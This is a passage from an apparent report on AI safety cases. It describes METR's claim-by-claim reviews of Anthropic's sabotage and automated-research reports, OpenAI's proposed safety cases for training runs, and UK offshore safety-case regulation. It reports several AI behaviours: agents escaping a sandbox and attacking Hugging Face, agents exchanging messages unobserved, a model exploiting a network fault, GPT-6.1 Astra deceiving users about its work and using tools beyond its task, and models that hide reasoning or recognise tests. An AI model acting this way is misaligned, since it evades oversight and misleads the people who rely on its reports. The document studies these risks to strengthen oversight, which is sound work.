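The argument against letting models clear flags may weaken as they improve. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will eventually have to justify not using it. For narrow factual claims, a model might eventually make fewer mistakes than a tired reviewer. A company could test this by planting faulty claims and counting how many the model clears. The model would have to catch about 300 planted faults without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that it clears fewer than one in 100 faulty claims.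 The five cases that Yu and colleagues used have only 203 elements in total, including the sound ones.

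## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review of their claims

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has at least three times let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grade its safety arguments claim by claim and publish the grades. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Each time, it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but was less convinced by the arguments for it. In one case, METR agreed with a conclusion but called the evidence for it "inadequate".

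Two of the three documents are about sabotage risk, the chance that a model with aims its developers did not intend will act on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe. The third is about models that could take over scientific research.

### A practice run with Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not quite negligible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says that the analysis took six months and drew on hundreds of people. The report was "not currently load-bearing", meaning that no decision depended on it, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Claude Opus 4 was below the level of ability at which company policy would require this kind of safety argument.

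The report lists nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model quietly doing bad work on safety research, and argues that Opus 4 adds little risk through any of them. Three general claims support this. The evidence for them includes ability tests, audits for hidden goals and observations of models in use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a verdict on each:

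| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's verdict | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks. | Agree | Very expensive supporting software might make it reliable at hour-long programming tasks. |
| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. | Mostly agree | The claim does not say how complex, and hiding a simple motive may take no written reasoning. |
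| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. | Mostly agree | It may recognise a test without saying so, and behave better. |

METR also grades the reasoning and the information behind each claim. It calls an issue "critical" only if it would make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion, and otherwise "significant" or "minor". A significant issue can leave a sub-claim in real doubt, but by definition it does not change METR's verdict on the main conclusion.

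The pilot's most useful result was a correction to Anthropic's report. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic checks this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out of the text. METR asked how much of this pressure Anthropic had put on the model, and Anthropic replied that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR probably would not have found the mistake by reading the report more closely, because Anthropic itself had believed the pressure was negligible.

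An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR did not complete all of its checks. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether theirs would match, but had done only one interview by publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. That estimate helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability.

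### Claude Opus 4.6 and the claim METR would not accept

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). As an extra precaution, it published a sabotage report on the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

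METR reviewed the report as it stood on 11 February and again after Anthropic had revised it. The two reviews have the same title, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out verdicts on 15 claims. These are the top claim and the four general claims that support it, with the verdicts from METR's second review (2026) alongside:

| Anthropic's claim | METR in February | METR in March |
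|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. | Agree | Agree |
| 1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals. | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Agree | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. | Uncertain | Uncertain |
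| 4. Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult. | Agree | Agree |

Claim 2 is only as reassuring as Claim 3. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of dangerous goals, and METR accepts that, but a model that had such goals and could hide them would have produced the same result. The hospital robot's 500 braking runs had a similar weakness.

Anthropic relied on scenarios that software generated afresh for each run, so that the model could not have learnt them beforehand. METR replied that a model can probably recognise an artificial scenario it has never seen before, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happens and how it changes the model's behaviour. METR also listed bad behaviour that the tests had not caught. It had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models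 in the same way. None of this behaviour was close to a plan for a catastrophe, but it suggested that the tests could miss bad behaviour, and METR could not rule out that they had missed something worse.

METR agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims (93 per cent). As with Aurora's percentage, this figure is less informative than knowing which claim is unresolved. Under a rule that any unresolved claim blocks the case, Claim 3 would have kept the top claim unresolved in both reviews. METR did lower its verdicts to "mostly agree" on three of the eight routes to catastrophe, because the argument about them relied on the same tests.

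METR still agreed with the top claim, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and said it would otherwise have been less confident. The lack of major incidents is fair evidence for some risks but weaker evidence for sabotage, because a model that was good at sabotage would leave few incidents to report.

### What changed between the two reviews

METR listed 8 significant and 15 minor issues in February, and 6 significant and 9 minor issues in March. The two significant issues it dropped were about Anthropic's arguments. One was that Anthropic, in Claim 1, attributed bad goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, although earlier stages could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly said which abilities sabotage would require.

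Most of the remaining issues needed new experiments. METR wanted Anthropic to train a model to conceal its reasoning and test how well it could do so, which is hard to do in the six days between METR's draft and Anthropic's revision. An author can fix the wording in a week, but a reviewer should expect gaps in the evidence to remain until at least the next report.

One remaining issue was that the 2026 report left out a condition stated in the 2025 pilot. The condition was that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, since the argument about sabotage at other AI companies would be much weaker if the condition failed. METR could notice the omission because it had reviewed both reports, which is a good reason to keep the same reviewer for several versions of a case.

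### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, a separate and broader document, includes a section arguing that Opus 4.6 could not automate research well enough to cause a catastrophe. Its older tests had become too easy to tell strong models apart, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) graded five claims:

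| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields. | Agree | Significant issues |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| The risk of catastrophe by this route is very low. | Agree | Significant issues |
| It would be very low even if every developer had similar models and practices. | Agree | Sufficient |
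| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, it must write fuller reports. | Agree | Sufficient |

The verdict of "uncertain" applies to an inference in the argument. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not do all of a researcher's work, but doubted that this made the risk low. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

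The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50 per cent. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then wrote in the *Risk Report*, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

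METR had already seen this result in the sabotage report, which gave it as 0 of 16. It objected then, as a minor issue, that the wording overstated the survey's findings, but it also wrote, incorrectly, that all five participants in the follow-up had changed their answers. When METR reviewed the *Risk Report* and asked for more details, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the published sentence inaccurate and raised this as a significant issue. It suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent.

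METR then dropped this issue in an updated review because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had not answered. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR (2026) published both reviews on 8 May, before Anthropic had revised the public report. An approver who read only the updated review would have seen a flag cleared because of a promised change. METR did at least disclose this and publish the original review alongside the update.

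Even the corrected sentence would support very little. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 per cent would give the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the count of worried staff but not raise it. The survey's title also said it was about ASL-4, the company's name for a higher safety level, and Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out. METR asked for neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "below 1 per cent".

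METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the original report. This included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research. Based on the original report alone, METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical.

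### Who chose the reviewer and what it saw

Anthropic asked METR to review the pilot. For that review and its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR read the full text, including passages Anthropic withheld from the public, and a review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. It could question staff in a shared chat channel, and asked for more than two dozen clarifications about Opus 4.6. For the section on automated research, Anthropic supplied a private document with the survey questions and other results, but only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. METR also lacked the expertise to check closely whether AI research is a good early warning for other fields, such as biological weapons.

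| | Pilot | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's official review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| METR's review appeared | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Days between | 69 | 29 | 63 |
| Model already in public use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 the day before METR's official review began, so for a month the public had the company's conclusion without METR's objections. When METR (2026) published its reviews, it was still waiting for the public version to be updated. The review of automated research came even later in the model's life, and METR had to point out that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

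Anthropic redacted five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and told the public little, although some of the information in one passage could have been published. METR's review of the redactions is useful because readers of the public version can't judge the redacted text themselves.

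METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review before publication. For the pilot, both sides understood informally that Anthropic would check only for confidential information. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to limit to redactions in future. Anthropic did not use the veto on these reviews, and METR's only change was to reword one minor point about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Even an unused veto matters, since a reviewer may soften a sentence to avoid a veto. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

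### The reports in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February 2026 and made Risk Reports a requirement. Each report must explain how the company's models, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic may report that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high and still go ahead. A report's top claim may therefore be much more qualified than "this model is safe enough".

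If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the policy requires both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to approve the report. The policy does not require both approvals in other cases, so the approver may be someone who manages the people who wrote the report.

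Under version 3.0, outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a high threshold for the first condition. Models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress must double for reasons that probably include automated research. METR's reviews were therefore voluntary for Anthropic. Under the policy, Anthropic only aims to have credible outsiders review the reports for weaker models.

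Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave the Trust power to request an outside review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. This is an improvement, since a company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026 and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested a review, and thought it should next time. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy. Flexible rules make it easier to adapt to surprises, but they give a reviewer fewer fixed promises to hold the company to.

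### Scrutiny or comment

METR's reviews have several features of real scrutiny and went far beyond what QinetiQ did for the Nimrod. METR found one error in Anthropic's beliefs about its own training and another in how Anthropic had counted a survey. It published a verdict of "uncertain" on a claim central to Anthropic's argument, and kept that verdict after Anthropic revised the text. Readers can also see which objections Anthropic answered.

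On the other reading, METR's reviews were only commentary. In the terms used for other cases, METR was a reviewer whose dispositions the approver, Anthropic, was free to ignore. METR could not hold back a release, and each model was already in use when its review appeared. Anthropic would not have had to do anything even if Claim 3 had stayed uncertain indefinitely.

The timing of METR's reviews also affected its verdicts. METR relied on weeks or months of uneventful public use, evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model. If METR had reviewed the automated research section before Opus 4.6 was released, it would have had little evidence beyond the survey and any tests of its own that it had time to run. METR says it might then have found critical issues. Its agreement in May 2026 is therefore poor support for the decision to release the model in February.

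A reviewer without a veto can still have influence, because a company that expects someone to check its survey will probably design the next one better. But that improvement comes too late for the model under review, and the next model may be more dangerous. To affect a release, METR would need to see the case beforehand, and Anthropic would need to require a named person to answer each significant issue before the model is released. Anthropic would still make the decision, but it would be harder to overlook an objection.

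Anthropic has since promised closer access. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others followed. By early October, less than a month later, no findings from embedded evaluators appear to have been published. Embedded evaluators could fill some of the gaps METR reported, for instance by reading the five employees' replies instead of a summary, or by interviewing more than one member of staff. They could also start work before a release, but whether they could delay it depends on what Anthropic agrees to do when they object.

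## OpenAI's safety cases for training and release

METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments appeared weeks after the public began using the models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for "structured safety documentation" much earlier, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A model often practises with real tools during such a run, so it can do damage long before anyone decides whether to release it.

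Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### The incidents behind the proposal

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists earlier warnings. In May, a team noticed that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

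Staff had therefore noticed the problem at least three times, but each time the testing continued or soon resumed. In August OpenAI made pausing the default. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. The rule would also have required a working monitor, and OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning did not run on those tests.

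OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold in August until it had more evidence of alignment, that is, that the model behaves as its developers intend. It restarted the run on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a research model found another way out during training by exploiting a fault in the network's settings. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and probably published its proposal during that pause.

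### What a training case would contain

The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. They are mainly a list of good practices, so the author of a safety case would still have to write the argument. The top claim might be "Continuing this training run does not pose an unacceptable risk", with sub-claims about alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the evidence that OpenAI wants for each. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

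| Sub-claim | Evidence OpenAI asks for | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Checked training data, grading that penalises cheating, and records of whether the model recognises tests | Would the model behave as well if it thought the task was real? |
| Containment | Repeated attacks on the sandbox and the systems around it, and transcripts that nobody can alter | Did the attackers try what a stronger model would try? |
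| Monitoring | A live system that catches nearly all misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run | Which harmful actions would look like ordinary work? |

People have to review some of the training data by hand. OpenAI also wants to set limits on test recognition and block a run when a model exceeds them, so this one piece of evidence would be enough to stop the run. It wants to keep the model's step-by-step reasoning away from the grading software, to avoid training pressure that Anthropic may have underestimated in its pilot report.

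The evidence for containment can go out of date during a training run. OpenAI suggests using checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, to attack the sandbox. If training works, the model will soon be more capable than the copy, so the result supports the containment claim for only a limited time. A safety case for continuing the run therefore needs to specify when to repeat the attacks.

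Monitoring that catches nearly all misaligned actions will probably also raise many false alarms. Suppose a model takes a million actions, ten of them misaligned, and the monitor catches nine of those but also flags one harmless action in 1,000. It would raise about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than one in 100 would be real, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them. In OpenAI's August design, automated investigators examine possible problems first, and only the most serious ones reach a person. This saves staff time, but software clears most of the flags, and people may never see the ones it clears wrongly. Monitoring in this design adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

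Mowshowitz outlines the operational part, which includes dissents. OpenAI links these with "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Their explanations could serve as defeaters. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run. The guidelines also cover audits, the ability to undo a stretch of training, and whether the list of residual risks is complete.

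For the investigations, Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. He is right that this matters for a safety case. If a model tries to leave its sandbox 50 times and fails each time, the attempts support the claim about containment but are strong evidence against the claim about alignment, and a log of only successful escapes would omit them.

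### Who can stop a model from advancing

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a process that continues after training. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in a sandbox without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, it becomes available to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage.

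Reviewers can't assume that a safety claim from one stage still holds in the next. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. During internal deployment, employees may give the same model access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. The claim "the model cannot reach the internet" is then false, even if it was well supported during research, and a reviewer has to reopen every claim that relied on it.

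Several people and bodies have some power over a model:

| Person or body | Published role |
|---|---|
| Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | Approve a training run under the September guidelines |
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Recommends what safeguards a model needs |
| OpenAI Leadership | Approves or rejects those recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board | Oversees the decisions and can require safeguards or halt a release |

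OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, sets out the roles of the advisory group and the leadership. In the terms used for other cases, the advisory group is a reviewer, the leadership is the approver, and the committee can overrule the leadership on safety. OpenAI's November description of their part in the staged reviews is looser. It says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so a model could advance without the group seeing the case.

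These powers apply to training runs, models and safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule that lets any of these people block the rest of the case by rejecting a single claim. A head of safety could presumably refuse to approve a run because of one weak claim, but an outsider could not tell from the refusal which claim it was. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, because the three approvers all come from one level of management.

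The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but doubts that the committee can supervise a company of this kind, because its members are part-time and have no publicly known dedicated staff. Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier sandbox failures before the attack on Hugging Face.

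OpenAI's written rules also lag behind its practice. When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. That version does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level of ability, but it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical without doing so. According to Not For Private Gain, a newer document that maps OpenAI's practices to legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026) omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

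It is less clear who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had split up the team that tested whether its models could aid biological or cyber attacks. Other groups took over its work, so the tests may well continue, but a reviewer would want to know who is now responsible for them.

### What happens to a model during a review

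OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use by employees in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The new tests are probably the most valuable result, because later models now have to pass them too.

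While the largest training run was on hold in August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather the missing evidence. It restored other work one task at a time, and moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. This was sensible because stopping everything would have prevented the experiments that might answer the objection. But smaller experiments may not show what a larger run will produce, so someone still has to judge how far their results apply.

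IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built an emergency "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The switch acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own. A person still has to give the order. In June, staff knew which test the suspicious activity came from and advised letting it continue, and a faster switch would not have changed that advice.

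### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day OpenAI published its guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. As Mowshowitz quotes the report, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had regressed in two areas compared with GPT-6 Astra:

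- **Honesty:** it was more deceptive in alignment tests, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done.
- **Scope:** it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

In a safety case, these findings would be counter-evidence to claims such as "The model reports its actions accurately" and "The model asks before it exceeds its task". If the top claim depended on both of these claims, either finding would be enough to block the release. The honesty problem would also weaken other evidence, since a reviewer could no longer trust the model's own account of what it did in a test.

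Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so a reviewer would also have to ask whether GPT-6 Astra was honest enough to begin with. It is not publicly known how large a decline in honesty OpenAI would have tolerated.

Researchers raised the concerns, but it is not publicly clear who made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee took part, or whether a written safety case was used. The September guidelines would not have required one, because they cover reinforcement learning and not deployment. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards, and wrote in the next sentence that it had "introduced" safety cases, without connecting the two. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for any model by the start of December.

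OpenAI gave up a major release after its own staff objected, and it said so publicly. Mowshowitz praises it for both. But on CNBC, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a risk, so there were both commercial and safety reasons to give up the release. A model that customers love but a reviewer considers unsafe would be a harder test of the process.

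OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models by giving the same base model further reinforcement learning. Some evidence, such as records of the data used for the base model, could carry over to those models, but results about honesty and scope could not, because the further training is meant to change those behaviours.

### Capability limits for the whole industry

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that a company that stops for a review may lose ground to competitors that don't. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the piece to 30 November. Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They also want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These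 limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

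Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose essay of 22 November led to the proposal, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek site Infocom. One reason is that companies divide text into pieces differently. If two models give the same passage a total probability of 1/64, but one divides it into three pieces and the other into two, their perplexities are 4 and 8. A shared standard would at least have to correct for this. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

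Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap, because developers use reinforcement learning to improve that kind of reasoning. During the stage for which OpenAI wants safety cases, a model could become much more dangerous without its perplexity crossing the threshold, and the "other evaluations" would have to detect the change.

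At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model reliably. OpenAI gives the example that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment", but they leave open who would exercise it, how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. Until those questions are settled, each company would in effect approve its own case.

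### Whether such a case could be convincing

Britain's AI Security Institute gives some support to OpenAI's timing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Feakins and colleagues had earlier criticised AI developers for starting their safety cases at the end of development. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism, although its guidelines start at reinforcement learning, after the developer has made many design decisions.

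Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the engineers' methods transfer so easily. A safety engineer first draws a boundary around the system, usually enclosing whatever the designer controls, and then specifies the environment where people will use it. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case will miss some risks. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a case about one agent in one sandbox would have left out the messages that agents exchanged. If the case had covered all the agents together, its writers would still have had to anticipate that the agents would reach another company's servers.

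The strongest criticism of the whole approach, Westover's (2026) *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's November proposal. Westover considers a scheme in which a company must halt development until outside auditors find its safety case convincing. This is stricter than the process OpenAI has described, in which the approvers work for the company or sit on its nonprofit's board. He argues that blocking deployments may come too late, and that thieves could steal a company's research even if it never released a dangerous model. Reviews during training partly address the timing problem, but they do little about theft unless the safety case also covers the company's security against outsiders.

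Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would then have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and a weak case could get a dangerous model approved. This argument is hard to dismiss for claims such as "the model has no harmful aims", because OpenAI itself says it is still "building towards" safety cases.

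Good grounds for rejecting a model are easier to find than good grounds for approving one. For example, seeing that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more often than its predecessor did not require knowing how to prove the model safe. A company could therefore already use such findings to stop a training run or a release, while treating a case with no open objections as much weaker grounds for going ahead.

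## Laws, standards and auditors: who may reject a claim

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves what to do when a reviewer objects to a claim. In Britain's offshore oil and gas industry, a company may not run a platform until a government regulator has accepted its safety case, and running one without that acceptance is a criminal offence. The requirement goes back to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died after explosions on a North Sea platform.

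### The offshore regulator's power to refuse

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new production platform sends its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting work. The owner of a mobile drilling rig sends one at least three months ahead. The case has to demonstrate that:

- the company's management system will keep it within the law, including when contractors do the work
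- the company has adequate arrangements for auditing that system
- the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it has assessed each major risk and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control it.

An offshore operator therefore cannot simply assume, as the author does in the GSN standard's example, that it has found every hazard.

An independent verifier must also examine the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident. If the verifier has reservations about the operator's list of that equipment, the operator may disagree, but the law requires it to record and consider those reservations before declaring the list suitable.

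The regulator is the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), where safety and environmental officials work together. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out a timetable for a production platform:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator submits the case. |
| 2–15 | An assessment manager reads it and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance. |
| From 16 | Specialists assess their own topics and raise issues. |
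| 17–104 | The operator answers the issues. |
| 85–120 | The manager checks progress and considers whether to ask for more time. |
| By 170 | The specialists finish their assessments. |
| 171–175 | The manager recommends a decision. |
| 176–180 | A separate decision maker accepts or refuses the case. |

For a mobile rig, the process takes 90 days. The specialists and the assessment manager are reviewers, as the term is used for other cases. The decision maker is the approver and has to sign a declaration first.

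By law, the regulator accepts or refuses the case as a whole, but it handles objections individually. A specialist raises an "Assessment Issue" if something missing from the case may leave people exposed to a major accident. According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025), each issue has its own reference number and needs its own response. An inspector who finds the response inadequate can send the issue back. Specialists cannot complete their assessment of a topic while it has unresolved issues, and in most circumstances the operator has to resolve them before the regulator accepts the case.

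Managers at the regulator can stop an issue before it reaches the operator, for instance because a colleague has already raised the same point. The stopped issue keeps its number, so the operator may notice a gap in the numbering.

Sometimes one specialist considers the case unacceptable while all the others would accept it. SACM's draft format would settle such a conflict by the order of the assessments in a list. Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2023), the specialists instead each write down their view and then meet. If they still disagree, the case manager tries to resolve the matter. After that, a panel with no involvement in the case examines the evidence, and an independent manager decides, ideally within 16 days of the first objection. The outcome goes into the record of the topic concerned, so the decision maker can see that the specialists disagreed.

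### Grounds for refusal and what acceptance means

Guidance for inspectors in HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* explains when a case is deficient. (HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, is Britain's regulator of workplace safety. The 2005 rules required much the same demonstrations.) An inspector can object if:

- required facts are missing
- the management system is unlikely to keep the operator within the law
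- the planned audits are unlikely to do their job
- mistakes in finding hazards or assessing risks probably make the resulting decisions invalid
- the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

Evidence that the operator is breaking safety law is also a ground for refusal, unless the breach is trivial or the case includes a plan to fix it. An offshore case can therefore be accepted with known faults, much as the Nimrod's was with its recommendations for "further work". The difference is that an offshore operator has a legal duty to follow the safety arrangements described in its accepted case.

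Even under this regime, inspectors accept a case based on what the operator has written and any clarifications, without verifying it, so HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious offence. HSE tells inspectors that "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove", and that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". A report on backup pumps that nobody had tested could pass the assessment, and the verifier or a later inspection would have to catch it.

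Acceptance can also lapse or be lost. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and submit any material change at least three months before it takes effect. The regulator can demand a revision, but must give reasons and allow at least 28 days. If it does not accept the revision, it can suspend the whole case, and the platform must then stop operating. The regulator can also prohibit operation if it considers the measures against major accidents insufficient.

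A company that disagrees can appeal to the Secretary of State, but under the 2015 Regulations the regulator's decision stands during the appeal. An idle platform may lose a great deal of money each day, so if an appeal suspended the decision, every operator would have a reason to appeal.

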